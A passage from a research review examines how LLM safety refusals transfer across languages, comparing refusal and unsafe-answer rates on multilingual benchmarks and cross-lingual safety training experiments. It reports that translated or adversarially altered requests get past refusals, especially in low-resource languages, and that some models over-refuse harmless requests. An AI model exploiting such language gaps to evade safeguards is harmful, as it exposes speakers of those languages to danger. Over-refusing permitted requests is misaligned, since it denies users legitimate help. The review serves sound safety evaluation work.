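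Here $d$ is 42 billion tokens, the amount used to train a model on the target language alone. A second model is trained on equal parts source and target language, and $n$ is the number of tokens it needs to predict the target language as well as the first. If $n$ is 84 billion, the second model has trained on as much target-language text as the first, so the source text didn't help and the score is 0. If $n$ is 70 billion, the score is 0.33. If $n$ is 100 billion, the score is −0.38, which means the source text made learning the target language less efficient.

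Longpre and colleagues found that transfer scores averaged −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Sharing a language family also helped, but less. English was among the five best source languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, French for 16 and, more surprisingly, Hebrew for 11. The full matrix covers 38 languages, but Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from other training results. The estimates were fairly accurate ($R^2 = 0.85$).

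Harmsen and colleagues took their transfer scores from this matrix. They kept the 24 languages with good coverage in Grambank, a database of grammatical features. This left 552 ordered pairs but excluded Spanish and German. For each language, they hid every pair involving it, fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to the remaining pairs, and predicted the hidden scores. This gave the correlations mentioned earlier, 0.705 for typological features alone and 0.62 for the control that used simpler descriptions such as script and family.

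That difference could easily be due to chance, since resampling the languages gave a 95% interval of −0.11 to 0.41. Choosing the model settings separately within each training split, so that the hidden language could not influence the choice, lowered the correlations to 0.580 and 0.571. The matrix therefore gives no good reason to prefer typology to the simpler descriptions.

There is also a problem with reading 0.705 as evidence for typological distance. The forest sees the full feature list of each language as well as the differences between them, and a feature list can work as a name tag. When Korean is the hidden language, the forest has still seen English as a source for 22 other languages, so it can learn that English is a good source without comparing English grammar with Korean grammar. In the terms of the regression described earlier, it may be learning source and target effects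 instead of the effect of distance. Three results fit this suspicion:

- A single similarity score for each pair, as already noted, reached only 0.04.
- The forest's correlation fell to about 0.41 when it had seen neither language of a pair.
- Giving each language another language's WALS features, while keeping its own Grambank features, raised the correlation to about 0.75.

Simple overlap measures did better than standard distances, though none did well. Subword overlap reached 0.22, a cosine distance from lang2vec 0.15 and script alone 0.14. These were linear models with one predictor each, so they were much less flexible than the forest.

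Harmsen and colleagues also asked whether English is a good source because of its grammar or because of its plentiful, high-quality text. They split each score into two terms:

$$\text{BTS}_{s\to t} = T_{s\to t} + b_{s\to t}$$

The resource-and-script term $b$ is the part of the score that a linear regression predicts from the numbers of Wikipedia articles in the source and target languages, whether their scripts differ, and the genealogical and geographic distances between them. Subtracting $b$ from the score leaves the typology term $T$, to which a forest was fitted using typological features. English had the best average score before the subtraction, but afterwards Marathi and Filipino ranked highest and English fell to ninth or tenth.

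This suggests that much of English's lead comes from its resources, but the effects are only roughly separated. Related languages tend to have similar grammar, so subtracting the effect of genealogical distance probably removes some of the effect of typology too. The regression for $b$ also predicted the scores of hidden languages no better than a simple average. Harmsen and colleagues present the fall of English as the reliable result and don't recommend Marathi as a training language.

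### Interventions on syntax

Transfer scores don't reveal whether a model processes two languages in the same way. Boguraev and colleagues tested this by changing activations. Compare "The man near the cabinet is" with "The men near the cabinet are". They searched for a direction $a$ in the activations that controls the choice between singular and plural, and then replaced the activation $b$ from the first sentence with

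$$b + \big((s-b)\cdot a\big)\,a$$

where $s$ is the activation at the same point in the second sentence and $a$ has length one. This copies the plural sentence's value along $a$ and leaves everything else alone. If the model now favours "are", the direction controls agreement in English. They then used the English direction on Italian sentences. If the Italian verb also switched, the model was using at least part of the same mechanism for both languages.

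The interventions targeted verb agreement, pronoun gender and a type of embedded question, using 15 languages in total and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They carried over between languages far better than in control tests, including between languages with different scripts. The study then related the strength of the effect to the syntactic distance between the languages, with separate terms for the model, source language and target language. The effect was significantly weaker between more distant languages at all nine sentence positions tested. Because the analysis allows for some languages being better sources or targets in general, this is better evidence that distance matters than a comparison from English alone.

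Distance was a slightly stronger predictor in larger models. The change was significant at three of the nine positions, and the largest model was only about three times the size of the smallest, so the result is weak evidence about today's much larger models.

Boguraev and colleagues also concluded that the amount of training data has little effect on this sharing, but that conclusion is less secure because they could test it in only one model, mGPT, with between 7 and 13 languages for each construction. The correlation between the amount of training text in a language and how much that language shared with the others was 0.23 for verb agreement and 0.20 for embedded questions, but 0.72 for pronoun gender. They also trained the interventions only on sentences that the model already handled correctly, so the results concern languages that the model has learned reasonably well and may not apply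 to a language such as Hmong.

The researchers also could not separate the effect of syntactic distance from that of shared vocabulary. In their sample, languages with similar syntax also shared more tokens and more cognates (words with a common origin), and they had too little data to estimate each effect on its own.

### Changing the main training language

In most models, the languages closest to English also tend to have the most training text. One way to separate the two factors is to test the same languages in models trained on different mixes of languages. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, compared LLaMA-2-7B, trained on about 90% English text, with Baichuan2-7B, trained on about 55% Chinese text. The models have the same size and basic architecture. The share of Chinese in their training data is very different, while Chinese grammar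 and script stay the same.

They measured how well each model's activations predicted people's brain activity, rather than how well the model performed a task. The brain scans came from 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. The table shows the results as a fraction of the best score possible given the noise in the scans. It includes XLM-R, which was trained on about 100 languages, for comparison.

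| Model | Main training language | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | English | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2-7B | Chinese | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | none | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The reversal rules out English simply being easier for models. Differences between the scanning sites can't explain it either, since both models were tested on the same recordings. Distance could still explain it, because changing the main training language also changes which languages are close to it. The French results help separate distance from training data. In Grambank, French differs from Chinese on 44% of features and English differs from Chinese on 48%, so if distance were the explanation, Baichuan2 should do slightly better in French than in English. It did slightly worse, which fits the data explanation, since the model was almost certainly trained on more English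 than French.

The difference is small, and three languages are too few to estimate the effect of distance properly. Guo and colleagues found an effect of distance in the English-dominant models even after controlling for training share, but they treat it as a hypothesis to test on at least ten languages. XLM-R's even scores suggest that broad multilingual training can make both distance and data share matter much less.

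The same design would give a cleaner test of safety transfer, because the experimenter also chooses the language of the safety training. Suppose researchers took the versions of LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2 from before any safety training, trained both on the same English refusals and tested them in Chinese. Typological distance and difference in script would be the same for both models. A regression across languages can't hold distance fixed in this way. If refusals carried over much better in Baichuan2, distance could not be the reason.

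The two models use different tokenizers, so the comparison would still not separate the effect of training data from the effects of subword overlap and the number of tokens per Chinese word. Pretraining two models with the same tokenizer and different mixtures of English and Chinese would solve this problem but cost much more.

### Why refusal may behave differently from grammar

In the review by Philippy and colleagues, the amount of target-language text in pretraining correlated strongly with transfer in inference and question answering, and less with transfer in tagging, parsing and entity recognition. Refusal is probably closer to inference, because it depends on what a request means. If so, the amount of target-language text should matter more for safety than for parsing, and the strong effect of shared names in the African study is a poor guide to safety transfer. The evidence on vocabulary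 overlap is less consistent. Two studies in the review found that it mattered more for grammatical tasks than for inference, and another found the opposite.

Models also learn grammar and refusal from different kinds of data. A model learns Italian verb agreement from Italian text, so it has already practised agreement in both English and Italian when researchers test for a shared mechanism. Ordinary web text contains few examples of an assistant declining a request. If the safety data is only in English, the model's refusals in Italian depend almost entirely on what it shares between the two languages. Linguistic distance might matter more for refusal than for grammar, because the model has no safety training in the target language to make up for poor sharing.

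A model can refuse a request after recognising only its general subject, whereas a parser has to get the relations between individual words right. If harmful requests in different languages produce similar activations, differences in word order or case endings may have little effect on whether refusal carries over.

Refusal is also closer to a yes-or-no decision, so transfer may fail more suddenly. Suppose a model refuses whenever its activation along some direction exceeds 5, and a typical harmful request scores 10 in English, 7 in Czech and 4 in Latvian. The score falls by 3 each time, but the model refuses the request in English and Czech and answers it in Latvian. A steady effect of linguistic distance could then produce similar refusal rates in most languages and much lower rates in a few, which a correlation coefficient would describe badly.

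Measurements from inside the model may therefore predict refusal better than fixed properties of languages. They already predict transfer better in tagging. For each token in some target-language text, Ebrahimi and colleagues found the five source-language tokens with the most similar activations, then ranked the source languages by how often they appeared, without using linguistic features. In their tests with the largest datasets, mBERT's average tagging accuracy was 74.6% after training on the five top-ranked sources and 70.6% after training on the sources that LangRank chose. The method needs no labels in the target language, and as few as 25 examples gave useful rankings for languages that the model represents well.

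## Refusal rates compared across languages

Most of the direct evidence on safety transfer comes from sending released models the same harmful requests in many languages and counting how often they refuse. These tests usually treat English as the only source language, so they can't fully separate the four explanations, but they rule out some simple versions of each.

### Data share in 24 EU languages

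Kanepajs and colleagues tested the data explanation directly. In 2024 they gave five leading models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of the 24 official EU languages. The requests came from OR-Bench, a test set for over-refusal, so the harmless ones sound alarming enough to put off a cautious model. Google Translate produced the translations, and GPT-4o mini sorted each reply as accepted, rejected or unclear. For each model, the team then fitted a logistic regression:

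$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log P$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model answers a harmful request, $p/(1-p)$ is the odds, and $P$ is the language's share of Common Crawl. If $\beta_1$ is negative, harmful answers become more common as the share falls. With natural logarithms, a tenfold drop in share multiplies the odds by $10^{-\beta_1}$. The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but only natural logarithms fit its significance levels. GPT-4o's coefficient is nearly four standard errors from zero with natural logarithms, but would be fewer than two away with base 10.

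The last two columns of the table are the fitted rates for a language with 1% of Common Crawl.

| Model | $\beta_1$ | Change in odds of a harmful answer after a tenfold drop in share | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | × 1.55 | 7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | × 1.41 | 6% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | × 1.26 | 1% | 71% |
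| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | × 1.26 | 1% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 | × 0.87 | 4% | 55% |

The effect was significant only for Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o. English has about 10,000 times Maltese's share, so multipliers that look modest add up to a large difference between the two languages. On the fitted curves, GPT-4o answers about 4% of harmful requests in English and 13% in Maltese, and Mistral Large 2 answers about 4% and 18%.

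The lack of a significant effect for Claude and Gemini is little evidence that no effect exists. Each answered only about 25 to 35 of its 2,400 harmful requests, so the estimates are very imprecise. An effect as large as GPT-4o's would fit their results at least as well as no effect. Llama 3.1 405B gave enough harmful answers to make an effect of that size unlikely, so at least one large model had no visible drop in safety in languages with a low data share.

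The regression treats all 2,400 replies as independent, although data share varies only between the 24 languages. A linear regression on the 24 rates is a fairer test, and it gives the same two effects with less certainty (adjusted $p = 0.001$ for Mistral Large 2 and 0.011 for GPT-4o).

Refusals of harmless requests didn't vary significantly with data share in any model. So where harmful answers became more common, the model was getting worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones rather than just refusing less of everything. Gemini had a low rate of harmful answers, but it also refused 89% of harmless requests, which makes the low rate look less impressive even allowing for how difficult those requests were.

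### What else could produce the slope

Kanepajs and colleagues didn't include linguistic distance in the regression, and their sample makes it hard to separate from data share. The predictor is the logarithm of data share, which stretches the extremes, so Maltese, Irish and English alone account for about two thirds of its variation. Maltese is a Semitic language and Irish puts the verb first, so both are structurally far from English. They are also the two EU languages that the makers of ChatGPT and Gemini did not claim to support. The languages with the largest shares after English are all Germanic or Romance. Linguistic distance or safety-data coverage could therefore produce much the same slope as data share.

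Script is a less likely explanation. All the languages except Greek and Bulgarian use the Latin alphabet, and those two have little influence on the slope because their shares are near the middle of the range.

The sample contains useful pairs for testing distance. Finnish and Danish have similar shares (0.35% and 0.45%), as do Estonian and Lithuanian (0.13% and 0.16%), but only Danish and Lithuanian are Indo-European. If distance mattered by itself, models should answer more harmful requests in Finnish than in Danish. But with 100 requests per language, the difference would have to be about seven percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, which is as large as GPT-4o's typical rate. Using more requests in the same languages would be an easy way to test the two explanations against each other.

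### Indic and European languages

*Lost in Translation?*, the 2026 study that attributes the gap between Indic and European languages to linguistic distance, sampled more distant languages. It used 280 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, and bilingual reviewers corrected the machine translations. The table shows averages over GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-32B.

| Language | Family | Refused | Answered harmfully |
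|---|---|---|---|
| English | Germanic | 39.3% | 4.7% |
| Hindi | Indo-Aryan | 43.8% | 6.1% |
| Marathi | Indo-Aryan | 40.7% | 10.4% |
| Assamese | Indo-Aryan | 29.9% | 10.2% |
| Gujarati | Indo-Aryan | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Kannada | Dravidian | 21.4% | 21.1% |

These results only weakly support linguistic distance as a predictor. Gujarati is closely related to Hindi and has similar grammar, yet its rates almost match those of Kannada, which belongs to an unrelated family. Data share explains Hindi's better result more easily, since Hindi has far more web text than the other four languages. Script could also contribute, because Marathi shares Devanagari with Hindi, while Gujarati and Kannada use other scripts. The averages also depend heavily on one weak model. Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to more than 45% of requests in both Gujarati and Kannada, so the other two models must have averaged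 about 10%.

The comparison with European languages is weaker still, because the European figures come from another team's tests. The English refusal rate was 82.7% in those tests and 39.3% in this study. This 43-point difference, due to test conditions, is more than twice the gap between English and Kannada within the study. On the study's own requests, the models refused slightly more often in Hindi (44%) than in English, so the gap between Hindi and French (over 80%) is not good evidence of a large loss of safety in Hindi.

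### Ten languages and six models

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) shows the clearest contrast between strong and weak models. It covers six models in ten languages, tested on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test set. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to plain requests, with no attempt to get around the model's refusals.

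| Language | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| Spanish | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| German | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 14.0 | 13.5 |
| Chinese | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Arabic | 5.5 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| Turkish | 6.0 | 5.0 | 12.5 | 28.0 | 46.5 |
| Korean | 5.0 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 24.0 | 42.5 |
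| Bengali | 8.0 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 38.0 | 54.0 |
| Swahili | 5.5 | 6.0 | 39.5 | 33.0 | 45.0 |
| Telugu | 4.0 | 2.5 | 35.5 | 49.5 | 50.0 |

Refusal rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 show no clear gradient across languages. With 200 requests, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The open models do much worse in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu), and Llama 3.1 8B also does badly in Turkish and Korean.

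The Llama results are evidence against script as the main explanation. Llama 3.1 8B was about as safe in Chinese as in German, but it failed in Swahili and Turkish, which both use the Latin alphabet. Chinese is also structurally distant from English, but plentiful Chinese text or Chinese safety data seems to have made up for that.

Linguistic distance looks more plausible as a predictor among the three medium-resource languages. Turkish and Korean put the verb last and build long words from suffixes, while Arabic, like English, puts the verb before its object and uses prepositions. Both Llama models gave unsafe answers at least 10 points more often in Turkish and Korean than in Arabic. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 requests, Llama 3.1 8B showed the same gap, but Llama 3.1 70B did no worse in Korean than in Arabic. Swahili also puts the verb before its object and uses prepositions, yet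 neither Llama model was safer in Swahili than in Turkish. Distance might therefore matter among languages with similar amounts of training data, while closeness to English might not make up for a shortage of data. Differences in safety-data coverage could produce the same pattern, and Meta hasn't disclosed that coverage.

Atil and colleagues also found that models tended to be safer in languages where their general accuracy was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and unsafe rate. This fits the data explanation. But pretraining text alone isn't enough for refusals to carry over, because they also fail in classical languages, which appear in pretraining data but are rare in safety data.

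### When better-resourced languages are less safe

Atil and colleagues conclude that high-resource languages are safer than low-resource ones on plain requests but more vulnerable to adversarial requests, which are altered to get past a model's refusals. On one kind of adversarial request, Qwen2.5 14B gave unsafe answers 99.5% of the time in English and 71.0% in Telugu. The rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 94.5% and 60.0%.

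That conclusion holds mainly for the open models. On the same adversarial requests, GPT-4o's unsafe rate rose from 15.0% in English to 82.0% in Bengali, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0% in English to 47.5% in Swahili. The likely reason is that an altered request works only if the model can follow it. A weak model does no harm in Telugu because it can't follow the request, but a strong model can follow it in any language, so only its refusals prevent harm. If so, improving a model's Telugu without improving its safety training in Telugu could make it more dangerous.

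English can also be the least safe language for requests without such alterations. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 16 mostly cheaper commercial models, run at different sampling settings to give 61 configurations. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages that Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023. English had the highest rate of unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations and all four of DeepSeek's. The Grok models' rate of unsafe answers averaged 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

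Incomprehension does not fully explain the Grok models' results in Bengali, since Zhang and colleagues found replies that showed it in only 2.2% of cases. They also repeated the test on part of XSafety, the set of about 28,000 requests from *All Languages Matter*. XSafety relied on Google Translate, whereas MultiJail used human translators. English was again the least safe language in 22 configurations, this time out of 53, and eight of the 22 were from OpenAI. Translation of any kind may make a request less effective, though Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely. They suggest that developers balance helpfulness and safety differently, but they have no explanation of the mechanism.

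None of the four explanations predicts that a model will be safest in Bengali. They all concern how much safety behaviour carries over from the source language, and so assume that it is strongest there. Grok's non-reasoning models gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of the English requests, so they had less safety behaviour to carry over.

Language also had little consistent effect on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, tested three models on harmful tasks in seven languages. For each task, an automated adversary made up to ten attempts, each a conversation of up to ten turns. The team compared languages using hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all earlier ones failed, divided by the same chance in English. A ratio of 1.5 means that each attempt is about 50% more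 likely to succeed than in English.

Of the 18 hazard ratios, only five differed significantly from 1:

- Gemini 3 Flash was easier to misuse in French, Ukrainian and Urdu.
- Qwen3-Next was harder to misuse in Hindi and Telugu.
- GPT-5.1 had no significant differences.

Chance alone would produce about one such result in 18. French is close to English, uses the same script and has plenty of text, so none of the explanations fit its place on the first list. The Telugu result probably reflects poor tool use. Qwen3-Next often called the right tools but didn't use them well enough to achieve the harmful goal. On a separate score that gives credit for partial progress, Telugu was among Qwen3-Next's two worst languages. All three models did about equally well on harmless tasks in all seven languages, so weak general ability can't be hiding a large gap in safety.

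A persistent adversary may also reduce the differences between languages. Suppose a model gives in to 20% of attempts in English and 40% in Urdu. If the attempts were independent, an adversary who made ten per task would succeed at least once on 89% of tasks in English and 99% in Urdu, so the twofold difference per attempt would almost disappear from the overall success rate. Hazard ratios compare languages attempt by attempt, so they are better evidence here than overall success rates.

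### What a refusal rate mixes together

An unsafe answer can result from a weak model, a difficult language, a difficult request or a bad translation. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these using item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance of a right answer depends on a pupil's ability and a question's difficulty. In their version, the probability that model $j$ responds safely to request $i$ in language $L$ is

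$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The first bracket is the model's ability, where $\theta_j$ is its safety in English and $\delta_{jL}$ is how much safer or less safe it is in $L$. The second bracket is the difficulty, where $\beta_i$ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English, $\gamma_L$ is the general difficulty of the language, and $\tau_{iL}$ is the extra difficulty of this particular request in this language. The parameter $\alpha_i$ measures how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability.

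The last term, $\tau_{iL}$, was large for many requests. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17–27% in the other seven languages. The term tended to be high for requests about theft and weapons and lower for those about discrimination. A refusal rate for Javanese therefore depends considerably on which subjects the test set covers.

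**Translation.** A bad translation can remove the harm from a request, and the model's reasonable answer then counts as a failure. GPT-4o accepted 19 of 256 harmful requests in Latvian. A native speaker checked those 19 and found that two had become harmless in translation. One, a question about exploiting a group of people, had turned into a question about drawing on the group's strengths. Without these two, the acceptance rate falls from 7.4% to 6.6%. If such errors are more common in languages with less text, they will exaggerate the effect of data share. But they would have to be much more common in Maltese than in Latvian to explain the whole slope for GPT-4o.

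Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found noticeable problems in 11% of the human translations they checked from MultiJail. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau$, although six severe mistranslations were among the 50 most extreme cases. However, $\tau$ measures differences between requests within a language. If all the Javanese translations were equally poor, the effect would appear in the general difficulty $\gamma$, and this test could not detect it.

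Most studies use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and its accuracy may vary by language. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's verdicts with those of two people using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Average kappa was 0.96 in English but about 0.73 in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. These figures are rough because there were only 30 answers per language. GPT-4o mini's unsafe rate also rose from 6.6% to 9.7% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, a shift as large as many of the reported gaps between languages.

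The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI developers, describes similar problems in a joint test by government AI safety institutes. Singapore's institute led the test, with partners from countries including Japan, Kenya and the UK. The test used more than 6,000 newly translated requests in ten languages. Automated and human verdicts differed most in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of web text, so the problem isn't confined to low-resource languages.

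**Incoherent answers.** In *Lost in Translation?*, about half of the replies in every language were neither refusals nor harmful answers. One model responded to a harmful request in Kannada with facts about the Kannada language and the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka. The study presents such evasions as a particular failure in Indic languages, but on average 56% of replies fell into neither category in both English and Gujarati. Atil and colleagues counted only unsafe answers, so a low rate in their results could reflect either refusals or nonsense. In the newer commercial models that Zhang and colleagues tested, only 0.7% of responses were invalid or missing.

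**Culturally specific harms.** Translated test sets mostly measure whether a model recognises harms that English speakers thought of. Native speakers examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme values of $\tau$ and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some of the 12 mentioned American institutions, and others sounded less threatening in the target language. Translated tests also leave out harms that have no English equivalent, so a model's failure to recognise those is harder to measure. The Frontier Model Forum adds that the same answer can be more dangerous in one country than another, for example where the law does little to restrict access to biological materials. A model could therefore score equally well in English and Telugu and still protect Telugu speakers less.

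### The gap in current models

On plain requests, the gap in leading commercial models is much smaller than it was in 2023. Atil and colleagues gave GPT-4o the AdvBench requests on which GPT-4 had failed 13.27% of the time in Bengali. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 0.77% in Bengali and 0.19% in English. Part of this improvement may be specific to AdvBench, which has been public for years and which developers may have used in training. On HarmBench, GPT-4o's gap between Bengali and English was still 4 percentage points.

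Small open models from 2024 still have gaps of 30 to 50 points, but newer ones can do far better. Qwen3.5-27B had an attack success rate of 0.4% across dozens of languages.

Developers publish too little about the newest frontier models to calculate a gap between languages. In September 2026, Anthropic reported combined results for Claude Fable 5.1 across Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave harmless responses to 94.67% of harmful requests through the developer interface with no system prompt (standing instructions that a company adds to each conversation), and to 99.53% on the consumer website, which has one. It refused 0% and 0.34% of harmless requests, respectively. If each language had the same number of requests, one language could have a harmful response rate of up to 37% through the developer interface, with the other six at zero. On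 the website, the maximum would be 3.3%.

Such an uneven result is unlikely. Differences between the same seven languages were reportedly minimal for Claude Mythos Preview, the model described in Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026). But all seven have far more text than Swahili or Telugu, so even a complete breakdown would not show how the models behave in the languages where earlier models failed most often.

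The institutes' joint test covered a wider range of languages, including Swahili, Telugu, Malay and Farsi. It found that safeguards against adversarial requests were the weakest of the five areas tested, especially outside English. However, it used two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and was mainly meant to develop a testing method.

Coverage of Africa is particularly thin. Swahili is the only sub-Saharan language in MultiJail, in the tests by Atil and colleagues and in the joint test. Results in Swahili vary greatly between models. On HarmBench, GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 5.5% and Qwen2.5 14B's was 39.5%. Atil and colleagues also did not find a Swahili speaker to check the automated verdicts. A good result in Swahili is weak evidence about Hausa, Amharic or Zulu, which differ from it in script, structure or amount of web text.

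## Training on one language and testing on others

Controlled training runs reduce the uncertainty about which languages a model's safety data covered. In these runs, researchers take a model that refuses few requests, train it to refuse in one language, and test it in others.

### One model, twelve source languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues built RefusEU, a set of preference pairs in 12 European languages, and used it to test how safety training in one language carries over to the others. They started from a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its refusal direction removed, which gave harmful answers to 59.4% of the requests in their test set. They used DPO to train 12 versions of this model, each on 2,889 pairs in a single language, and tested every version on 1,400 harmful requests in each of the 12 languages. All the languages use the Latin alphabet and had the same number of training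 pairs, so neither script nor the amount of new safety data can explain the differences between them.

Every version became safer in every language. Training in Latvian was the least effective, but it still cut the average attack success rate to 20.8%, about a third of the original rate. The averages in this table come from the team's 144 published rates.

| Language | Trained in it: average over 12 test languages | Tested in it: average over 12 training languages | Trained and tested in it |
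|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.5% | 11.8% | 0.9% |
| French | 3.5% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| German | 5.8% | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| Polish | 8.1% | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Spanish | 8.3% | 7.8% | 0.8% |
| Czech | 8.3% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| Slovenian | 10.8% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Italian | 10.8% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Slovak | 11.2% | 10.6% | 5.0% |
| Portuguese | 11.5% | 6.8% | 4.9% |
| Lithuanian | 15.1% | 13.2% | 5.0% |
| Latvian | 20.8% | 16.8% | 8.1% |

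The choice of training language made a big difference, and languages with more web text were generally better to train on. English, German, Czech, Slovak, Lithuanian and Latvian rank as training languages in exactly the order of their Common Crawl shares. Italian and Portuguese, which the study classes as high-resource, are exceptions because they were worse training languages than Polish and Czech, which it classes as low-resource.

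The quality of the training pairs doesn't seem to explain the ranking. A model learns less from a pair if the "rejected" answer is harmless. In a manual check of 100 pairs per language, the rejected answer was dangerous in 93% of the English pairs, 63% of the French pairs and 63% of the Latvian pairs. Yet French was the second-best language to train on, and Latvian was the worst.

English may have an advantage that comes from the starting model's earlier safety training rather than from web text. Meta had already safety-trained the model, and removing one direction from its activations may leave much of that training intact. If most of it was in English, training on a few thousand English pairs could be restoring refusal behavior the model had already learned. The experiment therefore doesn't show that English would be the best source for a model with no earlier safety training.

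English also had the third-highest attack success rate as a test language, even though its plentiful text might be expected to make it easy to protect. After training in Latvian, the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of English requests. But English started at 74.7%, compared with 26.2% for German. As a share of its starting rate, the English average is 16%, in the middle of the range. Latvian and Lithuanian are the worst on this measure too, at 31% and 32%.

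### Related languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Their evidence is that the two languages in each pair had similar attack success rates whatever the training language was. This shows that Polish and Czech respond similarly to safety training, but not that training in Polish is especially effective for Czech.

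To test that, one can compare each result with the rate to expect from the source and target averages alone:

$$\text{expected}_{st} = \text{source average}_s + \text{target average}_t - 9.72$$

Here 9.72 is the average of all 144 rates. For training in Portuguese and testing in Spanish, the expected rate is 11.52 + 7.78 − 9.72, or 9.58%. The actual rate was 2.07%, which is 7.5 points lower. The table gives this difference for six related pairs, first in one direction and then in the other. Negative numbers mean the model was safer than expected.

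| Trained in | Tested in | Actual rate | Expected rate | Difference | Difference in the opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian | Latvian | 13.79% | 22.18% | −8.4 | −6.3 |
| Portuguese | Spanish | 2.07% | 9.58% | −7.5 | −3.4 |
| Slovak | Czech | 4.61% | 8.76% | −4.2 | −3.0 |
| Polish | Czech | 5.60% | 5.73% | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| Slovak | Slovenian | 17.14% | 10.64% | +6.5 | −2.5 |
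| French | Italian | 13.36% | 3.73% | +9.6 | +0.4 |

Most of these pairs did better than expected, but French to Italian and Slovak to Slovenian did much worse. Leaving same-language results out of the averages doesn't change the sign of any difference in the table.

Typological distance and the Jaccard index are the same in both directions, so they can't explain why Slovak to Slovenian was 6.5 points worse than expected while Slovenian to Slovak was 2.5 points better. The test sets are too large for this to be sampling error, since a rate of 10% on 1,400 requests has a margin of about 1.6 points. It could easily be variation between training runs. The study reports only one run per source language, so nobody knows how much the results would change with a different random seed.

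A regression over the 132 results with different training and test languages estimates the effects of the training language, the test language, and whether the two belong to the same branch (Germanic, Romance, Slavic or Baltic). The training and test language effects account for about two thirds of the variation. Belonging to the same branch lowers attack success by 2.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.0, and accounts for only about another 1% of the variation. Without the two results that pair Lithuanian with Latvian, the reduction is 0.8 points, which is smaller than its standard error.

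The matrix suggests that the individual language has a large effect on transfer, which is consistent with data share as a predictor. The particular pair of languages seems to have a much smaller effect, and that effect is less certain. A finer measure of grammatical distance might predict transfer better than whether two languages belong to the same branch. The matrix also can't separate the effect of relatedness from that of shared vocabulary, because Czech and Slovak share many words and have similar grammar.

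### Replies in another language

The attack success rates don't show which language the model replied in. The 8B model answered 87% of Slovenian requests in Slovenian before the new training, but only 3.4% after training in French. The paper doesn't report which language it used instead, though it was probably English. The French-trained model's low attack success rate in Slovenian (1.4%) may therefore come mostly from refusals in another language.

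This may also explain why the Italian-trained and Portuguese-trained models did poorly. Averaged over the other 11 languages, the Italian-trained model replied in the language of the request 88% of the time and the Portuguese-trained model 83%. No other version exceeded 67%. If the model refuses more readily in English than in Slovak, a version that keeps replying in Slovak will look less safe than one that switches to English. The Italian-trained and Portuguese-trained versions both had attack success rates above 23% in Slovak.

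Switching languages can't explain the whole ranking, however. The French-trained and Lithuanian-trained models answered in the language of the request about equally often (45% and 42%), but the Lithuanian-trained model gave harmful answers four times as often.

The study didn't measure refusals of harmless requests either, so some versions may refuse too much. It did include 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, and another model scored how well each reply did the task from 1 to 5. In the six lower-resource languages, the average score was 2.05 before the new training and 1.14 after training in English alone. A score that close to the minimum suggests the English-trained model had become almost useless in those languages, whether because it refused, replied in English or wrote badly.

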